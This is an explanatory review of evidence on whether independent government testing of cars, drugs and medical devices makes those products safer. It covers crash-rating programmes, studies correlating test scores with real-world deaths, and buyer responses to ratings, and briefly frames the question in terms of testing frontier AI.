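# Does independent government testing make products safer? The evidence from cars, drugs and other goods, and what it implies for frontier AI

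## What product testing by governments is, and how its effect can be measured

Governments test products, or require others to test them, to reduce the injuries and deaths that products cause. They do this for cars, medicines, medical devices, household appliances and many other products, under legal arrangements that vary. In some countries an official must approve a new car before anyone may sell it, while in others the maker certifies the car and an official may check it later. Some tests have no legal force and are meant only to show buyers which product is safer.

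Cars offer the richest evidence on whether government testing reduces harm, because the United States has published crash-test results for nearly fifty years and also keeps detailed records of who died in which car. Governments now test frontier AI models too (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time), but no study has yet linked that testing to outcomes. Predictions of what it might achieve therefore have to rely on evidence from older products.

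The oldest relevant regime covers drugs. A 1938 US law required makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and a 1962 law required them to show that it worked too. Federal safety standards for cars followed in 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, published the first public crash ratings through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which began with model year 1979 cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by car insurers, started rating cars in 1995, and Euro NCAP followed in Europe in 1997.

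### Six testing regimes

| Regime | Example | Who does the testing | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating programme | US NCAP | Contractors working for NHTSA | A poor published score; the car stays on sale |
| Mandatory standard with self-certification | US car safety standards | The maker; NHTSA checks samples afterwards | Recall, fines, lawsuits |
| Government type approval | Cars in the European Union | A laboratory that the maker pays; a national authority decides | No sale |
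| Pre-market approval | Drugs in the United States | The maker; the FDA reviews the evidence | No sale |
| Certification by a paid third party | Medical devices in the European Union | The maker; a private body audits and reviews | No certificate, and so no sale |
| Inspection of products in use | Yearly car inspection in Great Britain | A mechanic at a licensed garage | The owner must repair the car |

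A rating programme publishes results but has no power to keep a product off the market. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, NHTSA buys base models from dealerships across the country, and five contractors crash them. Buying from dealerships prevents makers from supplying specially prepared cars. In the frontal test, a cable tows the car into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour with belted dummies in the front seats. NHTSA converts the forces on the dummies' heads and chests into a probability of serious injury, and the probability into a rating of one to five stars. The compulsory version of the test ran at 30 miles per hour when GAO wrote. The extra 5 miles per hour add 36 percent to the energy of the crash, which makes differences between cars easier to see. The programme is small. In fiscal year 2004 it ran 85 crash tests and 36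 rollover tests and cost $7.7 million.

IIHS and Euro NCAP work on the same principle but use different crash tests. *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010), a report for IIHS, points out that none of these programmes is part of government regulation. They put pressure on car makers by influencing what people buy.

NHTSA also administers the compulsory US standards, but it does not approve cars before sale. Instead, the maker certifies that each car meets every applicable standard. Under NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the maker need only use "reasonable care" in doing so. In a legal notice, NHTSA (2020) explained that a maker may base its certification on simulations or engineering analysis and need not run the official test. NHTSA runs that test itself if it buys a certified car to check, but GAO found that it checks only a limited number.

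In the same 2020 notice, NHTSA withdrew a view it had given Google in 2016. Google had asked about a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal, and the agency had answered that no maker could certify a car on which the agency could not run its tests. One of those tests needs a machine that turns the steering wheel. A US certificate is therefore a maker's promise about how the car would perform if tested, and for a few unusual designs the agency can't check that promise with its standard procedure.

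European governments approve vehicles before they are sold. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), an approval authority in a member state certifies that a type of vehicle meets the technical requirements. The authority can designate a "technical service", which is a laboratory or inspection body, to carry out the tests. According to the European Commission's *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars* (2018), the maker supplies about a dozen or more pre-production cars and pays the technical service directly. The Commission had proposed ending this direct payment, but Parliament and the member states refused. They did accept spot checks of cars already on the market, which the Commission said had been "virtually non-existent" until then. From September 2020, the rules require at least one check for every 40,000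 new registrations, or about 435 a year across the Union at 2017 sales.

Drug approval also comes before sale, but a drug can't be checked against a fixed specification as a car can. The FDA has to judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks in patients. The maker designs and pays for the clinical trials and submits the data. FDA staff review the data and inspect some of the trial sites, but the agency seldom runs a trial of its own. An advantage of drug trials is that they usually measure harm more directly than crash tests do, because they involve patients taking the drug rather than dummies.

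The European Union delegates the assessment of medical devices to "notified bodies", which the European Commission's *Notified Bodies* defines as organisations that a member state designates to assess products before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires each body to be independent of the maker whose device it assesses. But the maker pays the body and chooses it. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency tells makers that they are free to choose, as long as they don't apply to several bodies at once for the same device. Much of the work is on paper, and EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment* explains that a notified body usually audits the maker's quality system and, depending on the device, reviews its technical file.

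Inspection in use differs from all of these because it examines the individual object rather than its design. In Great Britain, most cars more than three years old need a yearly test, in which a mechanic checks parts such as the brakes, tyres and lights. Such a test can find wear and neglect, but it can do little about a car that was dangerous when new.

Governments commission the physical test themselves in only a few of these cases, chiefly NCAP and the spot checks of cars on sale. In the others they review, license or supervise, except for IIHS, which is a private body. Much of the evidence on "government testing" is therefore about independent testing more broadly, and some of it is about testing whose independence can be disputed.

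### From a test to an injury avoided

Crashing a car into a wall protects nobody directly. Several things have to happen afterwards before anyone escapes an injury:

1. The test predicts harm: products that score well hurt fewer people in ordinary use. Researchers call this predictive validity.
2. Buyers or regulators act on the result.
3. Makers change the product, and change it in ways that matter outside the test.
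4. Users do not undo the gain, for instance by driving faster because they feel protected.
5. Harm falls.

The regimes differ most in how a test result has consequences. Regulators can keep a drug or a European car off the market by refusing approval, whether or not buyers hear of it. Under self-certification, makers act out of fear of a recall or a lawsuit. A rating programme relies only on buyers. Granger Morgan, who chaired a National Research Council committee on safety information for car buyers, described this mechanism in *Using Safety Labels to Make Cars Safer* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2001). His committee wanted to give customers a clear summary of each car's safety and let competition force makers to build better cars. This may work even if few buyers look at the ratings, because a maker that expects bad publicity can redesign a car before any customers change their minds.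 Weak evidence that ratings affect buyers' choices therefore doesn't by itself show that a programme failed.

Buyers can also act on a test result without becoming safer. Crashing a car into a rigid wall roughly reproduces a head-on collision with an identical car, so GAO warned that frontal ratings can be compared only between cars of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. Morgan noted that when a very small five-star car collides with a large car that has fewer stars, the people in the small car may fare much worse. A family that replaces a heavy four-star car with a light five-star one may therefore be less safe, even though it followed the published advice as most people would read it.

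A test can predict harm very well and still have only a modest effect on total harm, because its effect is reduced at several steps and the reductions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a redesign which earns a top score cuts the risk of death by 20 percent, and that the programme causes this redesign in a quarter of the cars on the road. If all the cars are otherwise alike, deaths fall by 5 percent. If drivers then take more risks and this cancels half the gain, deaths fall by 2.5 percent.

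### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of a testing programme is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the programme. Researchers cannot observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. Four things make this difficult.

The most familiar is the selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from who uses a product and how. Deaths per car can be written as a product:

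deaths per car = crashes per car × deaths per crash

A crash test measures crashworthiness, the protection a vehicle gives its occupants in a crash, so it bears only on deaths per crash. The number of crashes per car depends heavily on the driver. Sports cars attract people who drive fast, so a sports car and a family car with identical protection can have very different death rates. Differences between drivers can also make a testing programme look more effective than it is. If cautious people seek out five-star cars, those cars will have fewer deaths even if NHTSA assigned the stars at random. Counting deaths per crash removes only part of this bias, because fast drivers also have worse crashes and reckless drivers are less likely to wear a seat belt.

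Harm may also have been falling anyway. US road deaths per mile travelled had declined for decades before the first federal car standards, as roads and medical care improved. Any programme that starts during such a decline will look successful in a simple before-and-after comparison.

Other rules introduced at about the same time make the effect of testing even harder to measure. GAO reported that US road deaths fell from 1.75 per 100 million miles travelled in 1993 to 1.48 in 2003, a drop of about 15 percent. The Department of Transportation credited the drop to a combination of higher belt use, less drunk driving, the compulsory standards and NCAP. Those figures don't show how much of it was due to NCAP. The overlap was about to grow, because NHTSA was then raising the speed of the compulsory frontal test to the NCAP speed. When a rating and a legal minimum push a manufacturer towards the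 same design, nobody can tell from the car which of them was responsible. Europe has the same difficulty, since Euro NCAP began at about the time the EU's first directives on frontal and side impact came into force.

The size of the effect is a further difficulty. Morgan's committee proposed a programme of labels and research at about $20 million a year, and he calculated that it would justify its cost if it prevented only about 10 deaths annually. Some 40,000 people were dying on US roads each year. Even if those deaths were independent events with a constant underlying rate, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 200, the square root of 40,000. A programme could easily repay its cost and leave no visible trace in the national figures. For this reason the better studies look at particular cars, crashes or places, and they use a handful of designs:

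- A paired comparison takes collisions between two cars and asks whose occupants came off worse, so that each driver's likelihood of having a crash drops out of the calculation.
- A comparison within a product line follows one model through a redesign, on the assumption that much the same people buy it before and after.
- A natural experiment uses a rule that reached some people or places and missed others for reasons unrelated to their risk, as when one state abolishes car inspection and its neighbour keeps it.
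- A randomised trial decides by lot who receives the test or the product, so that the groups differ only by chance in everything else.

Paired comparisons and comparisons within a product line can show that cars with better scores protect people better, but not that the testing programme led makers to build those cars, because makers might have built them anyway. To measure the programme's effect, a researcher needs a comparison group of people or products that it did not reach, and a national rating scheme reaches a whole market at once. The effect of inspection is easier to measure because a government can inspect some cars and not others, whereas it can hardly assign car models to drivers at random.

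## Whether crash-test scores predict deaths and injuries on the road

NHTSA had published crash-test results for more than a decade before it could check them properly against deaths on the road. The test measures how well a car protects belted dummies, and in the early 1980s too few American drivers wore belts for a useful comparison. Belt use rose after 1984 as more states required it, and by 1993 the agency's records of fatal crashes included enough belted drivers. Congress had meanwhile ordered the agency to find out whether the scores predicted deaths and injuries. The agency's most detailed answer was Kahane's *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994).

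### What happens when a good car hits a bad one

Kahane began with the problem that death rates depend on drivers as well as cars. Among cars of model years 1985 to 1987, the Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60. The Volvo could hardly have protected people nearly nine times as well. IIHS had adjusted such rates for car size and drivers' age and sex, but implausible gaps remained. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's adjusted death rate was about a third higher. The difference had to come from who bought the two cars, or from where and how they drove them.

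He solved this by studying only head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore belts and at least one of them died. Suppose a Volvo 740 and a Corvette, which weigh about the same, meet head-on. The Corvette's driver may be more prone to speeding, but speeding makes the collision more violent for both drivers. If only one survives, it is probably because that driver's car gave better protection or that driver was physically tougher.

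Most pairs are less evenly matched than this, so Kahane estimated from the crash records how much weight, age and sex matter. If W is a car's weight, A the driver's age, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, a typical version of his formula for driver 1 is:

z = 0.616 − 5.427 (log W₁ − log W₂) + 0.0531 (A₁ − A₂) + 0.34 (F₁ − F₂)

expected probability that driver 1 dies = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

For two cars of equal weight whose drivers are the same age and sex, z is 0.616 and each driver's probability of death is about 65 percent. The probability exceeds 50 percent because some of these collisions kill both drivers. In 100 fatal collisions between a 20-year-old man in a 3,000-pound car and a 50-year-old woman in a 2,500-pound car, the formula predicts that 9 of the men and 97 of the women die. A 1 percent weight advantage lowers a driver's expected risk by more than 5 percent, so Kahane corrected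 the listed weights of cars using the weights of cars that NHTSA had bought for testing.

He then found 396 collisions in which NHTSA had tested both cars, or a nearly identical version of each. If low-scoring cars protect people less well, more of their drivers should have died than the formula predicts.

One of the scores is the peak deceleration of the dummy's chest, in multiples of gravity (g). In 125 of the collisions, one car had scored above 56 g and the other had scored 56 g or less:

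| | Cars at 56 g or less | Cars above 56 g |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who died | 74 | 80 |
| Deaths expected from weight, age and sex | 77.6 | 68.2 |

The reduction in risk for drivers of the better-scoring cars is

1 − [(74/80) / (77.6/68.2)] = 19 percent

More than half of the measured effect depends on the adjustment being correct, since without it the effect would be only 7.5 percent. The better-scoring cars happened to be lighter, or to have older or more often female drivers, so the formula predicted more deaths in them than in the others.

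Kahane repeated the comparison using other definitions of good and poor scores, and the result was statistically significant under every definition in his summary.

| Good score, against poor score | Collisions | Lower risk of death in the good car |
|---|---|---|
| Chest: up to 56 g, against more | 125 | 19% |
| Head Injury Criterion: up to 1,000, against over 1,200 | 113 | 14% |
| Thigh loads: low on both legs, against high | 132 | 20% |
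| Good on all three, against poor on any | 118 | 21% |
| Weighted composite: up to 0.6, against more | 117 | 26% |

The composite converts the readings for head, chest and thighs into probabilities of injury and adds them with weights. Kahane estimated that when two cars of equal weight collide, the driver of the car with the better composite score has a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of death. This estimate is probably a little high, because he chose the weights that best fitted these particular collisions and chose the 56 g boundary in a similar way. In a stricter set of 310 collisions, where the crashed car also had to have the same number of doors as the tested one, the weighted composite did only slightly better than a plain sum. His conclusions give a more cautious range of 15 to 25 percent.

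The thigh result is odd, because leg injuries alone seldom kill. Kahane could not fully explain it, but he noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement and badly designed ones tend to do badly on at least one. A high thigh load may therefore be a sign that a car has other weaknesses. If so, the scores predict deaths partly because they reflect the general quality of a design, and a maker that improved one reading without changing the rest of the car might prevent fewer deaths than the better score would predict.

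The scores were also better at identifying bad cars than at ranking good ones. Cars with poor results had a clearly higher risk, but Kahane found no significant difference between cars with exceptional results and those with average ones. He could not assess any particular model because none had been in enough of these collisions. He excluded trucks for lack of data, and also left out side impacts, rollovers and drivers without belts. Cars became safer in head-on collisions as scores rose over the model years, but he declined to attribute the improvement to NCAP.

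### Swedish evidence on Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP's star rating for occupants combines a frontal and a side test. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared these stars with Swedish police reports of crashes between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. They included serious injuries, which are much more common than deaths, so they could use far more crashes than Kahane. They also didn't limit the crashes to head-on collisions.

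They sorted the crashes into those that injured both drivers (x₁), only the driver of the rated car (x₂) and only the other driver (x₃), and calculated

relative risk = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃)

The other cars in these crashes serve as a sample of ordinary traffic, which gives all the rated cars the same baseline. Among crashes involving three-star cars, 68 killed or severely injured both drivers, 59 only the driver of the three-star car, and 140 only the other driver. That makes 127 drivers of three-star cars and 208 drivers of other cars, a relative risk of 0.61. The relative risk was 0.65 for four-star cars and 0.92 for two-star cars, the same as for recent cars that Euro NCAP had not rated. Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than the rest.

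Part of this advantage came from weight, because the three-star cars were on average 190 kilograms heavier than the two-star ones. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kilograms changed the risk by 7 percent, and removed this effect to imitate a crash into a fixed barrier. The adjusted relative risks were 0.98 for unrated cars, 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four. By these estimates, a four-star car was 29 percent safer than an unrated car but only 21 percent safer than a two-star one. The four-star result is based on only 59 crashes with a death or severe injury.

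When Lie and Tingvall included minor injuries, which were far more numerous, the differences between star ratings disappeared. After the same correction for weight, the relative risk was 1.06 for two-star cars, 1.12 for three-star cars and 1.04 for four-star cars. Stars predicted a driver's risk of being badly hurt, but not the risk of being hurt at all. This concerned Lie and Tingvall because some injuries that police class as minor, such as neck injuries, cause lasting harm.

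A later and much larger Swedish study, *Developments in car crash safety*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, examined lasting harm directly. It used police reports of 202,360 two-car crashes and emergency hospital records of 57,863 injuries. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 22 percent (±4 points) lower risk of serious or fatal injury, a 40 percent (±16 points) lower risk of death and a 42 percent (±4 points) lower risk of permanent impairment.

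These differences probably partly reflect progress unrelated to the star ratings. No car had earned five stars by May 2000, so five-star cars are generally newer designs than two-star ones, and cars were improving quickly. Kullgren and colleagues found that the risk of death was 88 percent lower in models launched from 2015 to 2018 than in those from 1980 to 1984, though the margin of error was very wide, at 57 percentage points. Euro NCAP has also changed its tests repeatedly, so a five-star rating means different things in different years.

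Euro NCAP also rates how well the front of a car protects pedestrians in a collision. These ratings offer a different check, because pedestrians do not choose the car that hits them. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues (2011), in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, estimated the risk of permanent impairment from the injuries of about 500 pedestrians who went to hospital in Sweden between 2003 and 2010. The risk of at least 1 percent impairment was 17 percent lower for pedestrians hit by a two-star car than for those hit by a one-star car. The risk was 26 percent lower for at least 5 percent impairment and 38 percent lower for at least 10 percent.

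They found this only where the speed limit was 50 kilometres an hour or less. On faster roads there was no significant difference, perhaps because a softer bonnet matters less in a violent impact. A larger Swedish study, *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (2014), covered about 1,200 pedestrians and 2,000 cyclists. Pedestrians hit by high-scoring cars suffered 20 to 56 percent less harm than those hit by low-scoring ones, depending on the measure. The reduction was significant on every measure except the share of people with at least one serious injury. In both studies, differences in drivers' speed could explain some of the results. If cautious people buy the higher-scoring cars and brake earlier, the pedestrians they hit will have milder injuries whatever the shape of the bonnet.

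### American evidence on the IIHS tests

In the oldest IIHS crash test, only 40 percent of the car's width strikes the barrier, so a smaller part of the structure has to absorb the energy than in NCAP's test. IIHS rates the result good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, checked these ratings in several ways and found a clearer relation the more closely the crashes resembled the test. Cars rated good generally had fewer deaths per registered vehicle than cars rated poor, but cars with the two middle ratings did not always fall in between. In fatal two-vehicle crashes of every kind, the odds that the driver died were 34 percent lower in a vehicle rated good than in a similar one rated poor, but the difference was not statistically significant. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the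 odds were 74 percent lower.

The 74 percent figure is not directly comparable with Kahane's, which is about a third as large. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so when death is common, as it is in a file of fatal crashes, a large fall in odds means a smaller fall in risk. If the driver of the car rated poor dies in 65 of 100 such crashes, odds that are 74 percent lower correspond to about 33 deaths, or half as many. The estimate is also very imprecise, with confidence limits of 28 and 91 percent.

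IIHS later added a harder test, in which only 25 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) describes a study by Teoh and Monfort of drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics, they found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11 percent for acceptable vehicles and 5 percent for marginal ones.

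The reduction is probably modest because federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include frontal crashes of every kind. IIHS had earlier estimated that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with a good rating in the older test. If the whole benefit fell within a quarter of the deaths, the reduction there would be nearly half, but this is a guess. Unlike Kahane's comparison, this one could also be skewed by differences in crash severity, because it divides deaths by all frontal crashes that police recorded, and some drivers have more violent crashes than others of the same age and sex.

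### Studies that found little or nothing

Studies in other countries and with other methods have found less evidence that the scores predict injuries. *An evaluation of the EuroNCAP crash test safety ratings in the real world* (Segui-Gomez and colleagues, 2007) used a British database of crashes that investigators had examined in detail. Euro NCAP colours each body region from green to red according to the dummy's readings. For each region, the study tested whether people in cars with a better colour had milder injuries there, allowing for belt use, the relative weight of the vehicles and the severity of the crash. Those three factors predicted injury, but the colours did so only for the pelvis, thigh and knee in frontal crashes, where green went with milder injuries than yellow or red.

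Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton (2010), in *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test*, studied British crashes from 1996 to 2008. They found no significant relation between the ratings and death or serious injury, even among the 1,259 cases whose conditions were closest to those of the test. Some estimates suggested that drivers of worse-rated cars were at lower risk. Compared with drivers of cars that had the best head rating, drivers of cars in two worse classes had 0.6 times (confidence interval 0.2 to 1.7) and 0.8 times (0.3 to 2.1) the odds of serious injury. But if good cars cut the risk by 25 percent, drivers of worse cars would have about 1.3 times the risk, which is well inside both intervals. The British data therefore don't confirm the Swedish results, but they are too imprecise to refute them.

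In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, Harless and Hoffer (2007) found mixed results when they compared versions of the same model that had been tested separately. Drivers had a significantly higher risk of death in cars that NHTSA gave one to four stars than in versions of the same model that it gave five, and the differences were large. The IIHS ratings also predicted deaths in cars, although fewer models had gone through that test twice.

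The method showed no such relation for trucks. According to an announcement from Harless and Hoffer's university, *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars, But Not in Trucks* (2007), trucks with the worst rating had lower average driver death rates than trucks with the best rating in both testing programmes. Their study covered model years 1987 to 2001, and they urged caution about the IIHS results because the sample was small, especially for trucks. Kahane's favourable result can't offset this one, since he left trucks out. A plausible physical explanation is that the test wall simulates a collision with an identical truck, whereas a real truck often hits something lighter.

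### Why the answers differ

Harless and Hoffer thought that earlier American studies got different results because they looked at different kinds of crashes. Studies of crashes close to the laboratory test usually found that the scores predicted harm, and studies of less similar crashes found little or nothing. Farmer's results fit this explanation well, as do the pedestrian results if low-speed streets are closer to the test conditions. But it can't be the whole explanation. Segui-Gomez and her colleagues looked specifically at crashes that resembled the test and found no relation, while Kahane found a clear one in head-on collisions that included many speeds, angles and degrees of overlap that NCAP never tests.

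How well the scores predict injuries probably also depends on how severe the injuries are. Lie and Tingvall found a difference for severe injuries but none when they included minor ones, and Kullgren and colleagues found a larger difference for deaths than for serious and fatal injuries together. The 2007 British study used the whole injury scale, so any effect on the worst injuries would have been harder to see among the many slight ones.

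The studies also compared scores at different levels. Kahane and the Swedish researchers pooled groups of cars and used measures of overall performance, or readings that may reflect it. The British study applied a much more demanding test, checking whether the score for one part of the dummy predicts injury to the same part of a person. A chest score is one reading from one kind of crash, but people injure their chests in many ways. If scores mainly reflect generally good design, as Kahane's thigh result suggests, they could predict deaths across a fleet of cars but be of very little use in predicting injuries to a particular body part.

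Lie and Tingvall warned that their results did not prove that Euro NCAP has predictive value, "especially not for individual car model scores". Makers who care about safety generally do well in the test, but a car designed only to do well in the test might not protect people on the road. A buyer who compares two models by their stars is therefore relying on weaker evidence than the averages provide.

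Harless and Hoffer were university economists, but Kahane was evaluating his own agency's programme and IIHS was evaluating its own test. That is no reason to reject the favourable results, because the head-on method leaves less room for choice than most and Kahane published the caveats along with the numbers. But he chose the cut-offs and weights after seeing the crashes, and a study that fixed them in advance would be more convincing.

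### Can a study of crashes show that a car is safer?

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) reject nearly all of this literature because studies that look only at crashes miss the crashes that didn't happen. Drivers choose their cars, routes and speeds, and may take more risks in a car that feels safe, so a fall in deaths per crash doesn't establish that total deaths fell.

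A researcher who infers deaths per car from deaths per crash must assume that a car's design doesn't affect how often it crashes. Maheshri and Winston think this assumption is implausible. If a design cuts deaths per crash by 20 percent but its drivers crash 10 percent more often, deaths per car fall by only 12 percent (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If they crash 25 percent more often, deaths per car don't fall at all. Maheshri and Winston also reject the defence that crash-based studies are useful for narrower purposes, calling it "an empty vessel".

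This criticism is correct about claims of total harm, because none of the paired studies can measure how many people a better score saves. But the paired design deals with much of the critics' concern about selection when the question is only whether a good score goes with better protection once a crash has happened. It does so for two reasons.

Reckless drivers tend to have faster crashes, and in an ordinary comparison this makes their cars look worse. In a collision between two cars it does not, as the formula that Lie and Tingvall use makes clear:

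change of speed of car 1 = closing speed × M₂ / (M₁ + M₂)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the cars' masses. The closing speed is the same for both cars, whichever driver was speeding. If the masses are equal, both drivers experience the same change in speed.

Kahane had records only of collisions in which a driver died, so he couldn't know how many head-on collisions both drivers had survived. He could still compare the risk of death in good and poor cars. If there were N collisions between a good car and a poor one, the risk for each group was its number of deaths divided by N. Dividing one risk by the other cancels N and leaves the ratio of deaths, all of which were in the records.

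Other study designs lack this protection. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, an analysis of fatal US crashes, found no relation between IIHS side ratings and the survival of rear passengers in vehicles struck on their side. Of the 76 passengers in good-rated vehicles, 58 percent died, compared with 55 percent of the 60 in poor-rated ones. Maheshri and Winston's objection applies fully here because the data include only fatal crashes. A good-rated vehicle in which everyone survived is counted only if someone else in the crash died, so many cases in which these vehicles protected their passengers are missing.

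They do discuss a paired method, in which Leonard Evans compared belted and unbelted people in the same car. They object that people who travel together but differ in their belt habits are an unusual group. That objection doesn't apply to Kahane's study, because it compares strangers who collided head-on. But some selection remains. Buyers of high-scoring cars may be healthier or more often sober than other people of the same age and sex, and either difference could affect who survives. The data on belt use are also weak, because police often have to rely on what survivors tell them, though Kahane saw no reason why false reports would be linked to a car's score.

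Drivers who crash are also not typical of all drivers. If their collisions are unusually violent, the benefit measured among them might differ from the benefit to a careful driver in a milder crash. Lie and Tingvall found that the better-rated cars kept their advantage across the crash severities they could examine, but that range was narrow.

The paired design cannot show whether equipment prevents crashes. The 2014 Swedish pedestrian study estimated that cars with automatic braking and pedestrian detection might be in 60 to 70 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than expected. But *Vehicle safety tests, rankings, curb weight, and fatal crash rates*, a 2022 preprint by Robertson, reported that automatic emergency brakes in general were associated with higher death rates. Either result could partly reflect who buys cars with the equipment, the same problem that made the Corvette look nine times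 as dangerous as the Volvo.

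## Whether buyers act on published results

A published rating changes what people buy only if buyers notice it, understand it and choose a different car because of it. Kim and Martin (2021) point out in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that regulators use ratings in many industries, but researchers know little about what consumers learn from them. Most research on cars studies sales without examining whether buyers understand the ratings.

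### Sales in the week after a crash test

IIHS has measured buyers' response by telephoning dealers. In August 2012 it published the first results of its small-overlap test, and the Volvo S60 was one of only two models rated good. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, repeated the survey after IIHS announced results for small SUVs in May 2013. The Subaru Forester won the institute's top award, while the Jeep Patriot was one of five models rated poor. Interviewers spoke to managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships, some of whom gave sales figures for the weeks before and after the announcement.

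| Model | Result | Change in the model's sales | Change in all the maker's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 | Good | +41% | +18% |
| Subaru Forester | Top award | +14% | +11% |
| Jeep Patriot | Poor | −2% | +1% |

Three-quarters of the Subaru dealers said more customers were asking about the Forester, and 77 percent said customers had mentioned the maker's recent crash tests. Only 12 percent of the Jeep dealers said either of these things about their own cars.

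This is weak evidence of a lasting effect. The one-week rise in sales could have come from people buying a little sooner than they had planned rather than from new buyers, and the surveys cover only a few models. The people interviewed had a commercial interest in a good result, and they spoke one to two months after the announcement. Forester sales also rose only slightly more than Subaru sales overall. Good publicity for one model may help the whole brand, but a sales promotion starting that week would produce the same pattern.

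Weekly sales also change for reasons other than ratings. In September 2013 IIHS published its first ratings of systems that warn of a frontal crash or brake automatically. Over the following week, sales fell at all five makers whose dealers it surveyed, including those with the top rating. Sales of models with a rated system fell less than sales of Hyundai's models, which had no rated system.

If the figures are roughly right, good ratings attracted buyers but bad ones deterred hardly any. One likely reason is that Patriot buyers never heard about the car's rating, since Jeep dealers had no reason to mention it. This would limit how much a testing programme can do about the worst cars.

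### What an award adds to sales

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used a much better source, the registrations of more than 5 million new vehicles in Texas from 2014 to 2019. They examined how much the IIHS "Top Safety Pick" award adds to a model's sales. Comparing the sales of winners and losers would not show this, because a winning car may also be better built or better looking.

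They solved the problem by using changes in the rules. To win, a car must reach a minimum grade in each of several tests, and IIHS revised the list for every model year from 2015 to 2019. Headlights did not count in 2017, for example, but in 2018 a winner needed headlights that were at least acceptable. Two cars with identical results in every test, one from each model year, could therefore differ in whether they had the award. Duong and Scott estimated:

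log(sales) = β × award + effects of each test result + effect of the model + effect of the city, make and year

The effects of the test results control for differences in measured safety. The model effect limits the comparison to the same model in different years, and the last term controls for events such as a good year for Toyota in Houston. The coefficient β then measures the effect of the award itself.

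The study's preferred estimate of β, the effect of winning the award, is 0.111, or about 11 percent more sales. That would raise a typical model's market share from 0.6 to about 0.66 percent. The estimate was 0.158 when the equation left out the test results, so some of the apparent effect of winning came from the qualities of the cars that won. As a check, the study applied earlier years' criteria to current cars and found no significant effect on sales, as one would expect if buyers respond to the actual award.

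The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.056, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25 percent. It also includes the effect of advertising. Makers and dealers promote cars that have won, so some buyers may have responded to a commercial without looking up a rating. Duong and Scott got estimates of a similar size for NHTSA's five-star rating, where the data were patchier, but they describe these as statistically insignificant in the text and mark them as significant in the table.

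An 11 percent rise in sales matters a lot to a maker but has only a small direct effect on safety. Award winners accounted for 46 percent of sales in the Texas data. If they drew their extra customers evenly from all other models, fewer than 3 buyers in 100 bought an award-winning car because of the award. Using Texas collisions between two vehicles, Duong and Scott estimated that the award is associated with a 0.018 percentage point lower risk of a death in the vehicle, a reduction of about 16 percent from the average risk of 0.11 percent. (They give this as 160 percent, which is impossible and looks like a misplaced decimal point.) Moving 3 percent of buyers into cars that are 16 percent safer would prevent about one death in 200 among people in new cars. A rating programme with a large effect must therefore work mainly through makers, who may redesign a car to win those sales.

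### Stars, badges and labels

How a programme presents its results affects what buyers learn and what makers have a reason to improve. NHTSA and IIHS measure forces and distances on continuous scales but report the results in only a few grades. In the IIHS side test, the grade for the car's structure depends on how close the pillar between the doors is to the centre of the driver's seat after the crash. IIHS combines this with grades for four regions of the dummy's body, and each region gets the worst grade among its measurements. Two cars with the same final grade may therefore differ considerably. NHTSA's star ratings separate cars even less, because most cars it tests earn four or five stars.

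Coarse grades can give a maker more incentive to improve a product that is near a threshold. A car just below the threshold for five stars gains a whole star from a small improvement, whereas on a continuous scale its score would barely change. But the maker gets no credit for improving the car further once it has five stars, and may not try to reach a threshold that is very high. The agency could in theory set its thresholds where they do the most good, but it would need to predict how every maker will respond.

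Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, concluded that the thresholds do more harm than good. They combined test measurements, vehicle features and death records into a continuous score, the probability that a driver dies in a given car. They then simulated which cars Americans would have bought between 2013 and 2017 if they had seen this score. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4 percent, or about 1,850 a year. They thought carmakers would have to cut their safety efforts a great deal to cancel this gain.

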